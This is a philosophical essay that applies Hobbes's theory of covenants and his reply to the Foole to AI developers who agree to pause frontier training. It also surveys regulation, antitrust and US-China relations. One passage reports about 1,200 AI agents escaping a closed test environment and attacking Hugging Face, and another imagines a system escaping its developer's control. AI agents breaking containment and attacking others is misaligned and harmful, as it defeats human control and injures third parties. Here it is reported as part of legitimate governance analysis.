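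Eggers (2009), in *Liberty and contractual obligation in Hobbes*, rejects the idea that covenants bind people regardless of their interests. A person may promise sincerely and still have a different will when the time comes to perform, and nothing in Hobbes's psychology allows him to fix his later will in advance. Eggers thinks the obligation lies instead in the harm a breach would cause, including the possible failure of the attempt to escape from war.

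This is close to the prudence reading that Gauthier, Kavka and Hampton share. It gives developers a reason to keep to a pause that nobody can enforce, if breaking it would start a race that left the company that broke it worse off too. The reason would be weak for a company that could cheat undetected or that expected the pause to collapse anyway.

Crooked Timber's *Puzzling about Hobbes and obligation* (2008) tentatively distinguishes general duties from special ones. People without a government might owe no general duties of justice, but they could take on a special duty by a voluntary act, and breaking that duty would be unjust. This fits chapter 13, where Hobbes says that nothing can be unjust in a war of everyone against everyone. It fits chapter 15 less well, because Hobbes says there that covenants, the usual way of taking on special duties, are not valid until a civil power exists.

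The two statements in chapter 14 can be reconciled. Where there is no court, someone who performs first and is then cheated cannot recover what he has lost. The weakness of words therefore explains why suspicion is serious enough to end a covenant, but a new fact is still needed to cause the suspicion.

For this reason, the better reading of chapter 14 is that these covenants are valid until a new cause of fear appears. However, this reading does not resolve the difficulty in chapter 15, where Hobbes says the cause of fear is present as long as there is no government. A developer that wants to be free of an agreement will prefer chapter 15, while its partners will prefer chapter 14.

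### A six-month pause

Suppose three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, sign an agreement on 1 February not to carry out training runs above a certain size for six months from 1 March. No government or court will enforce it. All three are due to stop on the same day, but each must stop before it can be sure that the others have, so each bears the same risk as a party that performs first. Before 1 March, Alder wants to withdraw.

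If such covenants are void from the start, Alder does not need a reason to go back on its promise. The companies have only exchanged promises, so Alder commits no injustice by breaking its own, whatever the others have done. It still has the inner duty to seek peace, so it must be ready to pause if someone can offer it real security. If the covenant is instead valid until a new cause of fear appears, Alder has to give a reason, and it matters which one.

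#### A rival's profit motive

Alder cannot withdraw on the ground that Birch would make a great deal of money by breaking the pause, because Alder knew when it signed that Birch wanted profits. Birch could make the same argument about Alder, and if the argument worked, every unenforced agreement between companies would be void as soon as they signed it. The exception is the version in the *Elements*, under which Alder could withdraw on this ground if it judged that the profits made a breach likely.

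A change in Birch's incentives is a harder case. Suppose on 10 February a customer offers Birch an enormous contract for a model that Birch could finish in time only by training in April. The offer is new, but it comes from the customer and does not show what Birch intends. If Birch accepts, Alder has good reason to think Birch no longer means to pause.

#### A rival's earlier broken promises

Alder might instead cite two public promises that Birch broke last year. If Alder knew about these breaches when it signed, it is like someone who makes a covenant with a known covenant-breaker and then cites his record, which Hobbes calls "against reason".

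If Alder discovers the broken promises only on 12 February, the answer is less clear. In *Leviathan*, the cause of fear must be one "arising after" the covenant, and Birch broke these promises before it. The note in *De Cive* is more favourable to Alder, since it requires only that a new cause "appear". Hobbes's reasoning also favours Alder, because Alder could not have accepted a risk it did not know about. The discovery should therefore count as a new cause, unless Alder could easily have found out before signing. Alder would still have to judge whether two broken promises on other subjects give it reason to expect Birch to break this covenant too.

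#### A leaked order

On 20 February a newspaper publishes an order, dated the day before, in which Birch's head of research tells staff to prepare a run of twice the permitted size for 15 March. This is the clearest ground for release, because Birch gave the order after signing the agreement and it concerns exactly what Birch promised not to do.

Alder should nevertheless find out whether the document is genuine and what the run is for. If Birch told its staff to prepare the run only as a precaution in case Alder or Cedar broke the pause, the order resembles the traveller's sword and is evidence of fear rather than of a plan to cheat. Alder judges this for itself, but it must judge sincerely. If it had already decided to leave and was waiting for an excuse, the order is not its real reason for leaving.

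The order is not evidence against Cedar, and Hobbes states his rule for only two parties, so it does not settle what Alder still owes Cedar. If each pair of companies exchanged separate promises, Alder is no longer bound to Birch but is still bound to Cedar. If each company promised to pause only in return for both of the others pausing, Alder is no longer bound to Cedar either, because Cedar's pause cannot replace Birch's. The companies probably meant the second arrangement, since a pause would be worth little to Alder while Birch kept training, but they would do better to say so in the agreement.

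#### A fourth company outside the agreement

A fourth company, Elm, has signed nothing. On 22 February, Alder learns that Elm plans to train a very large model in April. This does not release Alder under the note in *De Cive*, because the sign has to come "from the other part", here Birch or Cedar. Elm's plan is new, and *Leviathan* speaks more broadly of "some new fact", but in both books the fear that voids a covenant is the fear that another party will not perform, and Elm has promised nothing. Its plan would matter if it changed what Birch or Cedar did. For example, if Birch responded by preparing a forbidden run, Alder would have the same ground for release as in the case of the leaked order.

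Alder may reply that it trusts Birch and Cedar, but that the pause has become too dangerous. Hobbes says that a person can never give up the right to defend his life and his means of living. Alder would then be relying on that right rather than on suspicion, and would have to show that Elm threatens its survival, not only its lead.

Alder could also get out of the agreement without breaking its word. For Hobbes, a covenant ends when it is either performed or forgiven, so Alder can ask Birch and Cedar to release it. If Elm is a danger to them too, they have the same reason to agree. The three companies could also have avoided the problem by writing into the agreement that it would lapse if an outsider trained a larger model.

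## The Foole and the developer whose rival has already held back

So far Alder has looked for reasons to think Birch will not keep its word. Now suppose the two companies agree to pause in turn, because the same small team of auditors will examine both companies' models. Birch will stop its large training runs from March to May, and Alder from June to August. Birch keeps its promise, the auditors examine its models, and on 1 June Birch starts training again. Alder is now the second performer. It cannot use suspicion as an excuse, because Birch has already done everything it promised. But if Alder pauses, it will lose three months and get nothing more from Birch in return.

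Hobbes gives the argument for breaking faith at this point to the Foole.

### The case for breaking faith

The Foole says in his heart, and sometimes aloud, that there is no such thing as justice. Hobbes adapts the line from a psalm in which the fool says that there is no God. Hobbes's Foole also denies God, so he does not fear divine punishment. He accepts that people make covenants and that others call it injustice to break them, but he asks whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable. He argues that each person has to look after his own preservation and contentment, so it is reasonable to keep covenants when that benefits him and break them when it does not.

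Hobbes shares some of the Foole's premises, which puts him in an awkward position. In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, he says that people's voluntary acts always aim at some good to themselves. The Foole adds only that the most reasonable actions are those that best serve a person's ends. On Monday, the owner of the newly painted kitchen will be poorer if he pays the decorator, and the kitchen will look the same either way.

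The Foole is most confident when the prize is large enough to let the winner ignore "the power of other men" as well as their insults. His example is an heir who kills the king, even his own father, and so takes over the courts and soldiers that would have punished him. Hobbes finds something similar in the English lawyer Edward Coke, who wrote that if the rightful heir had been condemned for treason, the crown would still pass to him and the condemnation would lapse at that instant. Hobbes complains that by such reasoning "successful wickedness hath obtained the name of virtue". This Foole does not need to hide what he has done, because nobody can punish him for it. Alder would be in his position if three more months of training gave it a system so powerful that no rival, customer or government could punish Alder.

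### Hobbes's reply

Hobbes first sets aside promises where neither side has any security. That leaves cases where one party has already performed and cases where some power will make him perform. Kiesselbach observes that almost all of the argument concerns the first kind, since few people would doubt that keeping a covenant is reasonable when a court will make the other side keep it too. The agreement between Alder and Birch has no court to enforce it, so it is the kind that Hobbes has to defend.

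Hobbes then distinguishes a wise action from a lucky one. If an action foreseeably tends to destroy the man who does it, an accident may still turn it to his advantage, but that does not make it reasonable. Betting your house on one horse is foolish even if the horse wins. The Foole therefore has to show that successful usurpers had good reason to expect success, not just that they succeeded.

Hobbes's main argument is that in a condition of war nobody can hope to protect himself by his own strength or wit, so everyone needs confederates for their common defence. A man who breaks his covenant "declareth that he thinks he may with reason do so". No group that understands this will take him in, or keep him once it learns what he did. He may find a group that misjudges him, but he could not reasonably count on that mistake when his life depended on it.

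Hobbes has a separate answer about taking a kingdom by rebellion. He says that a rebel cannot reasonably expect to win, "but rather the contrary", and that if he does win, he teaches others to take the kingdom from him in the same way.

Hobbes states his conclusion rather oddly. He asks whether it is against reason for the second party to perform and answers that it is not, which strictly means only that performing is allowed. But a few lines later he calls justice a rule of reason that forbids us to do anything destructive to our lives. He must therefore think that breaking faith is unreasonable, and only the argument about allies could show this.

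### How likely success would have to be

Suppose the Foole gains G if he breaks his word successfully and loses L if he fails, both compared with keeping it. If his chance of success is *p*, his expected gain is *p*G − (1 − *p*)L, which is positive only if *p* is greater than L/(G + L). If G and L are both 100, his chance of success must be above 50 per cent for him to expect a gain. If L rises to 900, because nobody will help him after a failed breach, his chance must be above 90 per cent.

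Hobbes says what matters is what a person can "reckon upon", which the class notes *Philosophy 433* take to mean the good a person can expect, given the probability of each outcome. On that reading, Hobbes has to assume that the chance of success never reasonably appears to exceed the bar. He has good reason to set the bar high, because losing every ally would be terrible. But he also needs the chance of success to be low, and the size of the loss doesn't establish that, since a man might face certain death if caught and still be almost sure of getting away.

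Robson (2015) reports in *Two Psychological Defenses of Hobbes's Claim Against the “Fool”* that the philosopher Gregory Kavka raised this objection to Hobbes. On this objection, the breach is rational if discovery and punishment are unlikely enough and the gain is large enough. A bigger prize also lowers the chance of success the Foole needs. With L still at 900, a prize of 8,100 lowers it to 10 per cent.

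Hobbes might reply that death is infinitely bad, so no prize could justify risking it. But keeping a covenant can also be dangerous. If Alder's pause carried even a tiny risk of death for someone, keeping the covenant and breaking it would both have an infinite expected loss, and the company could not choose between them by comparing those losses.

Kavka offers a better defence. According to Kiesselbach, Kavka thinks that people in Hobbes's theory choose rules to live by, not single actions, and that they discount ordinary calculations of interest when a disaster is possible. Stephen Darwall says that the parties face uncertainty rather than risk, because they do not know the probabilities at all. If either is right, Hobbes has to show only that a person in the state of nature cannot trust his own estimate of the odds and that a mistake could ruin him, not that every breach is likely to fail.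 This agrees with Hobbes's remark in chapter 14 that in the natural condition people discover who is stronger only "by the event of battle".

The defence is less useful when failure would do only limited damage. A shopkeeper who opens on a Sunday after his neighbour has closed on an earlier one may lose a friend and some customers, but he probably won't be ruined. If the worst Alder could suffer was the loss of two contracts and some goodwill, Kavka's rule about disasters would not apply, and Alder would again have to compare G with L.

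### Cheating in secret

Suppose Alder announces on 1 June that it has stopped training but continues in a data centre that no outsider knows about. It has broken its covenant without declaring that it has.

Kiesselbach argues that Hobbes's reply works only against covenant-breakers whom other people can identify, and so leaves the Foole unrefuted where it matters most. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* similarly objects that Hobbes equates breaking the rules with announcing it in public. The problem goes back at least to Plato's *Republic*, in which a shepherd finds a ring that makes him invisible, kills the king and takes the kingdom. Vanderschraaf (2009), in *The Invisible Foole*, imagines the Foole wearing this ring and points out that ordinary criminals can come quite close to having one, for instance by wearing a mask to rob people or shopping with a stolen card number.

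Kiesselbach thinks that Hobbes came to see the difficulty. In the 1668 Latin edition of *Leviathan*, Hobbes cut the lines in which the covenant-breaker declares that he thinks breach reasonable. He never asked what would happen if the covenant-breaker was safe, and Kiesselbach concludes that he knew he had no answer. Hobbes's motive for the cut is a guess. He could also have decided that the word "declareth" was misleading and that his argument did not need it, since a secret cheat relies on other people's mistakes as much as an open one does.

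Hoekstra defends Hobbes by distinguishing three kinds of Foole, as Springborg (2010) explains in *Hobbes's Fool the Insipiens, and the Tyrant-King*. The Silent Foole keeps his opinion of justice to himself, the Explicit Foole says it aloud, and the Flagrant Foole breaks his word so blatantly that he might as well have said it. Hoekstra thinks Hobbes is arguing only against the Explicit and Flagrant Fooles, who ruin themselves by warning everyone not to trust them. If so, the argument succeeds, but it gives Alder no reason to close the hidden data centre.

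Springborg objects that Hobbes's Foole speaks first in his heart and only sometimes with his tongue. She thinks Hobbes had a more frightening figure in mind, since the Latin psalm calls the fool *insipiens*, which she translates as a madman, and medieval artists often painted him as a tyrant or a rebel king. Her account explains why Hobbes moves so quickly from breaking promises to seizing a throne, but it does not answer the secret cheat.

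Peter Hayes, whom Robson cites, holds that the silent fool is the only one worth arguing against. Robson also concentrates on the secret cheat, because announcing that you cheat can only reduce what you gain by it. If Hobbes can show that cheating secretly is unreasonable, cheating openly must be unreasonable too. Hoekstra may be right about what Hobbes intended, but a reply that covers only people who cheat openly would not reassure anyone considering performing first.

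Robson tries to strengthen the reply by arguing that people who cheat get used to it, feel less guilt, cheat more often and so run a growing risk of being caught. If the risk is 5 per cent each time, a person who cheats ten times has about a 40 per cent chance of being caught at least once. But his profits grow too. With G at 100 and L at 900, each breach gains him 50 on average, and the tenth is worth as much as the first. Repetition makes cheating unreasonable only if he becomes careless or if one discovery exposes everything he did before.

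Robson adds that the guilt itself, and the misery of coming to believe that nobody can be trusted, may hurt even a cheat who is never caught. But he admits that someone with three months to live, who could hide a single fraud for that long, seems to have good reason to commit it.

A company cannot easily keep such a secret, because it needs other people to do the cheating. Alder needs engineers to run the hidden data centre, and suppliers to provide the chips and electricity. If fifty people know about it and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of telling an outsider, the chance that at least one talks is about 40 per cent. If G is 100 and L is 900, the breach is worth attempting only when the chance of discovery is below 10 per cent, so Alder should not attempt it. The engineers may also feel guilt, which a company does not, and this makes them more likely to talk.

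### Repeated dealings and the last one

Even when everybody can see who has cheated, Hobbes's reply to the Foole works only if the others act on it. Vanderschraaf reads the reply as a claim about ongoing dealings. He borrows David Hume's example of two farmers who could help each other with the harvest. The farmer whose crop ripens first has no reason to return the help once his own corn is in. The other farmer foresees this and does not help him, and both lose their crops. But if they expect many more harvests, each has a reason to return the favour.

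In Vanderschraaf's version, each party gains 1 whenever both perform. A party who cheats gains 1 + *g* once, and after that nobody deals with him. If he expects *m* exchanges in all, keeping faith gains him *m*, so it is the better choice when *m* is greater than 1 + *g*. For example, if cheating once gains him as much as four honest exchanges, he should keep faith only if he expects more than four exchanges.

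Vanderschraaf answers "it depends" to the question of whether Hobbes refuted the Foole. The others might trust everyone regardless of what they do, in which case the Foole should cheat them all. They might trust nobody, so that he has no reputation to lose. The community might be about to break up. And if everyone knows which exchange will be the last possible one, nobody has a reason to perform in it, so nobody has a reason to perform in the one before it, and so on back to the first. Vanderschraaf credits this argument to Kavka and the philosopher Brian Skyrms.

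In *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986), Hampton also considers whether the long-run benefits of cooperation could make it reasonable to keep agreements. If they do, then people in the state of nature fight largely because they are too short-sighted to see those benefits. But then far-sighted people should be able to trust one another without a sovereign, and Hobbes wanted to prove that they need one. The class handout *Hobbes's Laws of Nature* asks whether the reply to the Foole "prove[s] too much" for this reason.

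Hobbes can answer that a person may have good reason to perform and still not do it. He thinks ambition, greed and anger regularly lead people to break their promises, and someone who performs first cannot tell whether his partner is far-sighted or short-sighted. Birch took this risk in March. *Hobbes' Reply to the fool* criticises both Kavka's and Hampton's reconstructions but agrees with Hobbes that keeping covenants is rational.

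Lovett, in *Hobbes's reply to the fool and the prudence of self-binding*, reads the passage as an unfinished argument that it is prudent to bind oneself. Gauthier argued that it is rational to become disposed to cooperate with others who are disposed to do the same. Alder had a clear reason to want to be trustworthy in March, since otherwise Birch would not have paused. In June, however, Birch's pause is over, so Alder cannot lose it by cheating. The Foole will say that Alder should have seemed trustworthy in March and should now do as it likes. Answering him requires showing either that a company cannot seem trustworthy for long without being so, or that its reasons for binding itself are still reasons to keep its side of the agreement when the time comes.

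### Whether Hobbes binds the second performer

According to the English *Leviathan*, Alder must pause. Hobbes says that whoever performs first in a contract merits what the other party promised and has it "as due". He also says that prisoners of war whose captors trust them to pay a ransom must pay it, although no court has authority over both sides.

Worsnip explains how the duty could arise even if the original agreement bound nobody. Neither party has to go first, but once one has, the other can no longer refuse on the grounds that it might be cheated. On this view, Birch did not have to pause in March, but its pause put Alder under an obligation.

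Worsnip admits that this conflicts with passages where Hobbes says that there is no injustice without a civil power. He suggests, very tentatively, that Hobbes may have noticed the conflict. In English, Hobbes asks about cases where one party has performed *or* a power can compel performance. The Latin edition changes "or" to "and", so both conditions must hold. If Hobbes meant the change, his reply to the Foole no longer covers Alder. But one altered word is slim evidence that he had given up the view, and the rule about ransoms makes little sense without it.

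Alder's duty depends on Birch having actually paused. If Alder discovers in July that Birch secretly trained a large model in April, Birch never performed its side, and Alder may treat the covenant as broken. But Alder has no grounds to object that Birch is training hard in July, because their agreement allows that.

The answer would be different if both companies had agreed to pause together for six months and Alder wanted to leave after four. Each would have paused for four months and would still owe the other two. Birch would not be a first performer waiting for Alder to perform in return, so the rule about new causes of fear would apply to the remaining months. Alder could not leave just because it had benefited from the first four.

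Birch might also have paused without any agreement, hoping that Alder would follow. Alder would then have received a gift and would commit no injustice by continuing to train. But the fourth law of nature, gratitude, requires a person who receives a gift to try to ensure that the giver has no reasonable cause to regret it. Hobbes reasons that nobody would begin to trust or help others if givers regularly had cause to regret their gifts. Alder should at least avoid using the pause to hire away Birch's researchers. It should also look for a safe way to respond, such as a pause of its own, which could be shorter than Birch's.

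### A winner that needs nobody

Now suppose Alder believes that with three more months it could finish a system able to do its researchers' work, run its factories and defend Alder against any attack. Everyone would know that Alder had cheated Birch, but Alder would no longer need anyone's trust.

If Alder is right about the system, Hobbes's main argument, that a covenant-breaker risks exclusion, no longer applies, because exclusion does not hurt a company that can do without partners. Alder also doesn't have to think about future dealings, since this would be the last one that mattered. Hobbes bases the need for allies on the rough equality of human beings, which might not hold between the owner of such a system and other people. He accepts something like this in chapter 15 of *De Cive*, where he says that if one man had been too powerful for all the others to resist together, that man would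 have had no reason to give up his natural right. Hobbes is explaining God's right to rule there, but the Foole could quote the passage in his own defence.

The calculation also favours the Foole here. If Alder values total victory at a hundred times what it would lose by failing, the chance of success needed to justify the gamble falls to about 1 per cent. Alder could therefore accept Hobbes's claim that a rebel should expect to fail and still think the gamble worthwhile.

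However, Alder would have to break its promise before it had the system that was supposed to protect it. In June it still depends on its staff, its investors, its chip suppliers and the government of the country where it operates. Any of them could abandon it or stop it during the three months it needs. Birch, having just seen Alder break its promise, could join with Cedar to overtake it. Weaker parties can also act in secret, and an engineer who copied Alder's model for a rival could eliminate its lead in an afternoon. Vanderschraaf makes a related point about the shepherd, who could still be harmed while his ring made him invisible.

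Alder should also doubt whether winning would be worth as much as it thinks. The companies agreed to pause so that auditors could examine their models. Alder would be skipping its own examination, so it would know less about whether its system would do what it wanted. If the system escaped its control, Alder would have finished first without gaining the independence it broke its word to get. If Alder won only a temporary lead, it would have shown every other developer that the best time to race is when a rival has stopped.

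These are good reasons to think that Alder's chance of complete success is small. Whether they are enough to rule out the breach depends on how one reads Hobbes. If he wants people to maximise their expected gain, a small chance of an enormous prize may still justify the breach. Kavka's rule is a firmer reason against it, because a failed attempt could destroy the company and nobody can tell a 1 per cent chance of winning from one in a thousand. But the rule is no reason for a developer to hold back if it has strong evidence that it will win, or believes that it will be destroyed if it waits.

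Worsnip thinks that covenants bind people even against their own interests, and on his view the size of the prize would not matter. He takes Hobbes's phrase that an action "tends" to a person's destruction to mean that it would destroy the person if others did the same to him, however unlikely they are to do so. Alder would not survive in a world where every company cheated whoever had performed first, so on this reading it must not cheat Birch. The Foole will ask why he should care what would happen if others copied him, since they cannot do so after his victory. Worsnip can reply that Alder accepted a duty when it made the covenant, but that does not show the Foole that breaking faith is against his own benefit, which is what Hobbes set out to show.

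Hobbes therefore has a strong case against breaking a promise for an ordinary commercial lead, because Alder would still need people who had seen it cheat. His case is weaker when the prize would make Alder independent of everyone, and then it rests mainly on the difficulty of knowing that the prize is real. So before Birch goes first and pauses in March, it has to consider both whether Alder usually keeps its promises and whether Alder believes that one more training run could win the race for good.

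## Whether frontier developers are in a state of nature

The example of Alder and Birch left out courts, but real developers are subject to them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI are American companies, and if one of them stopped paying for its chips, the supplier would sue and probably win. So the fourth step of the argument, that no common power could compel frontier developers to hold back, already looks doubtful.

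Hobbes's description of the state of nature supplies four tests. The first, which is his definition, is that the parties have no common power with the right and the force to compel them all. The other three explain why the condition is so dangerous: the parties can destroy one another, they have no assurance of what the others will do, and each has to judge its own danger because nobody else will. Two neighbours who distrust each other may lack that assurance, but they are not in the state of nature if they live under a working government.

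Whether two developers are in a state of nature may depend on the matter at issue. Suppose Alder and Birch are both in San Francisco. If Birch's engineers break into Alder's computers and copy a model, Alder can call the police, and if Birch breaks a contract to lease it a data centre, Alder can go to court. But if Birch begins a training run ten times the size of any before it, Alder may have nobody to appeal to. The two companies therefore seem to be under government for theft and contract, but in the state of nature for the pace of development.

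For Hobbes, people can lack a rule on some matter and still be under a sovereign. In chapter 21 of *Leviathan*, he says that where the sovereign has made no rule, subjects may act or not as they see fit, and that this liberty depends on "the silence of the law". A town with no rule about bonfires has not returned to the state of nature on that matter, because the council can pass a rule next week and anyone whose shed burns down can already sue. A developer that pleads the state of nature therefore has to show that no sovereign power exists over it, which the absence of a rule does not prove.

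Developers can hurt one another. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, recounts that in July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from OpenAI's closed test environment. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's models. A developer can evidently injure another company without meaning to. But according to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI had connected it with its own tests. In a state of nature, there would be no law enforcement to report it to.

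### What the law can compel

The European Union has the kind of power Hobbes had in mind. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It may demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, and tell a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the European market. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act covers American and Chinese companies if they sell in Europe.

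However, the Commission's power concerns models on the market, and the Act mostly does not regulate research and testing before that point. A developer could train a very large model in Texas, use it to help build the next one and never offer it to a European customer. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden also object in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that the Act does not directly address the danger that AI might cause human extinction. Alder can appeal to the Commission if it worries that Birch will sell a dangerous model in Paris, but it probably has no authority to appeal to if it worries that Birch will train one.

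California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, mainly requires disclosure. The largest developers must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, and must report serious safety incidents to the state. The law sets no limit on training, but the state can fine a developer for failing to follow its own framework, so a company that has promised in it to hold back a certain kind of model has to keep that promise. Hobbes would have called this a bare promise, but California has attached a penalty to breaking it. The developer can still release itself from the promise by rewriting the framework, as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons.

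New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, likewise requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, compared with up to $1 million for each violation in California.

These sums matter because Hobbes holds, in chapter 28, that a penalty smaller than the benefit of the crime is the price of committing it rather than a punishment. A company with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. If it could gain a month's lead by hiding an incident, the fine alone would hardly deter it, although the publicity might. Three per cent of the same revenue is $1.2 billion, which is much closer to what Hobbes meant by terror.

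Rivals can learn more from outside audits required by law than from a developer's published plan, because the developer is no longer assessing itself. Such audits help with the third test, assurance, and with the fourth, since someone other than the developer judges the danger. But an auditor's finding that a model is dangerous cannot stop its release unless the law also gives someone the power to act on it.

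The American government has the force to punish AI developers. When Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, the Defense Department stopped using them and labelled the company a supply chain risk, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. The department was acting as a customer, which does not give it the legal authority to stop a training run. But if Congress passed a law, the government could presumably punish a company at least as severely for developing AI too fast.

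### The White House Accord

The government chose a gentler method on September 29, 2026, when President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (xAI's parent) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the arrangement.

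The Accord is not a law. It has no government-appointed auditor or single method of testing, so each company can choose who examines it. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the president called the approach "self-policing". It adds that in June he had ordered a scheme, also voluntary, for the government to examine frontier models before their release.

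On 3 December officials met the signatories to set dates. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by that date, but none agreed to delay a model.

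*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also calls the Accord voluntary, which in Hobbes's terms makes it much closer to counsel than to a command. The signatories have a common power over them, but on this subject it has chosen to advise them. If Birch never hires an auditor, Alder can complain to the White House, which can embarrass Birch or perhaps take its business elsewhere, though neither is a penalty under the Accord.

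The Accord could still become enforceable indirectly. If a developer wrote its promise of an outside audit into the framework that SB 53 requires it to publish, California could fine it for skipping the audit. It might then be prudent for a rival to ask each signatory to include the promise in its framework. A company that intends to keep the promise loses little by agreeing, so a refusal would give the rival some reason to doubt that intention.

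### Agreements among subjects

Developers might try to supply the missing rule themselves by agreeing to slow down. In chapter 22 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes calls alliances of this kind leagues. A league connects people by covenants, and if nobody has the power to compel them to keep their covenants, it is "so long only valid as there ariseth no just cause of distrust". This supports the reading of chapter 14 in which such covenants hold until a new cause of fear appears.

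Hobbes thinks leagues between states are lawful, and useful while they last, because states have nobody above them. But subjects of the same state can each obtain their right from the sovereign, so they have no need of private allies, and a league between them will "savour of unlawful design". Hobbes says that such a league is unjust if its purpose is evil. If the state does not know its purpose, he says, the league is dangerous to the public and its members are wrong to conceal that purpose.

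In the same chapter, Hobbes complains that merchants who form a company become the only buyers of some goods and the only sellers of others, so they buy at low prices and sell at high ones, which hurts people at home. He would have let them combine in foreign markets as long as they kept competing at home.

Agreements between competitors are suspect under American competition law for similar reasons. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, as Lawfare quotes it, prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements, such as those fixing prices, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge others by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Holland & Knight warn that a court could see an agreement to slow AI development as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. The National Cooperative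 Research and Production Act, which shelters some joint research, would protect such an agreement only in part.

Hua and Belfield had pointed to this conflict between cooperation and competition law five years earlier, in *AI & Antitrust* (2021).

 

Within days of the developers' September statements, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one. Similar public statements by several executives do not prove that they made an agreement.

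By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The term "moat-digging" comes from Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who suspects the companies want rules and an exemption to keep smaller rivals out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Hobbes would have shared the suspicion, but he would also have approved of the companies asking for permission. He held that a private association is lawful if the state allows it, and companies that ask are at least not hiding their purpose.

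Developers may not need permission for every kind of cooperation. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, has offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. However, the 2014 official statement he mentioned as a template covers sharing technical information about cyber threats, and does not settle whether rivals may agree on when to train or release a model.

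A developer can also ask the Justice Department to review a planned agreement, but Just Security notes that this often takes months. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* suggests that a professional body could instead forbid its members to build unsafe AI, as a medical association might forbid a dangerous treatment. The paper claims only that there is an arguable case for judging such a ban under the rule of reason, not that the ban would survive. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether agreed slowdowns needed special protection.

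Hobbes ends chapter 14 by saying that an unlawful covenant does not bind, even if the parties swear to it. If a court held that the six-month pause signed by Alder, Birch and Cedar broke the Sherman Act, Alder would owe the others nothing under it, and would not need a leaked order or any other cause of fear to be excused. But Alder could not claim to be in the state of nature, because a common power would have judged the agreement and forbidden it. Alder would also still be free to pause alone, since the Sherman Act is concerned with agreements.

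### Developers under different governments

An American developer and a Chinese one have no common government, so the first test has a different result for them. Hobbes offers the relations between sovereigns as his best real example of the state of nature. In chapter 13, he says that kings are always in "the posture of gladiators", with their weapons pointing and their eyes fixed on one another, by which he means their forts, their guns along the frontier and their spies.

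The United States and China fit the description fairly well. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers on 16 November 2026, and that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. China's commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. On 15 November, the US and nine partners, including Japan, India and the UK, had signed a declaration on securing AI supply chains, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Hobbes would call that declaration a league between states and would not object to it.

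After a summit in September, the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to set up what the White House calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue, with its next meeting due by November, and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Such a channel may remove one cause of distrust by preventing an accident from looking like an attack, but it gives neither side any power to compel the other.

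In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that no major military operation should begin without a person involved and that this had nothing to do with competition. The agreement does not limit AI training. In Hobbes's terms, it is a covenant between sovereigns that both must keep performing, so it holds until one of them has just cause for distrust.

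Reports differ on whether such a limit is likely. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the Shenzhen talks that regulation could hamper innovation, while Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said that both leaders wanted regulations. Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a duty under international law to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They base this duty on the right to life and on the principle that uncertainty does not excuse delay, but accept that no framework for this exists. Hobbes would say that such a duty binds a sovereign's conscience, but binds its actions only when it has enough security.

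Yet Hobbes says that sovereigns avoid the misery individuals would suffer without a government, because their forts and armies protect their subjects' work. People in both countries still farm, trade and build data centres. A state is also harder to destroy than a person, whom a single attacker can kill in their sleep. Governments therefore have more time than Hobbes's individuals to test each other's promises, and a better chance of surviving a mistake.

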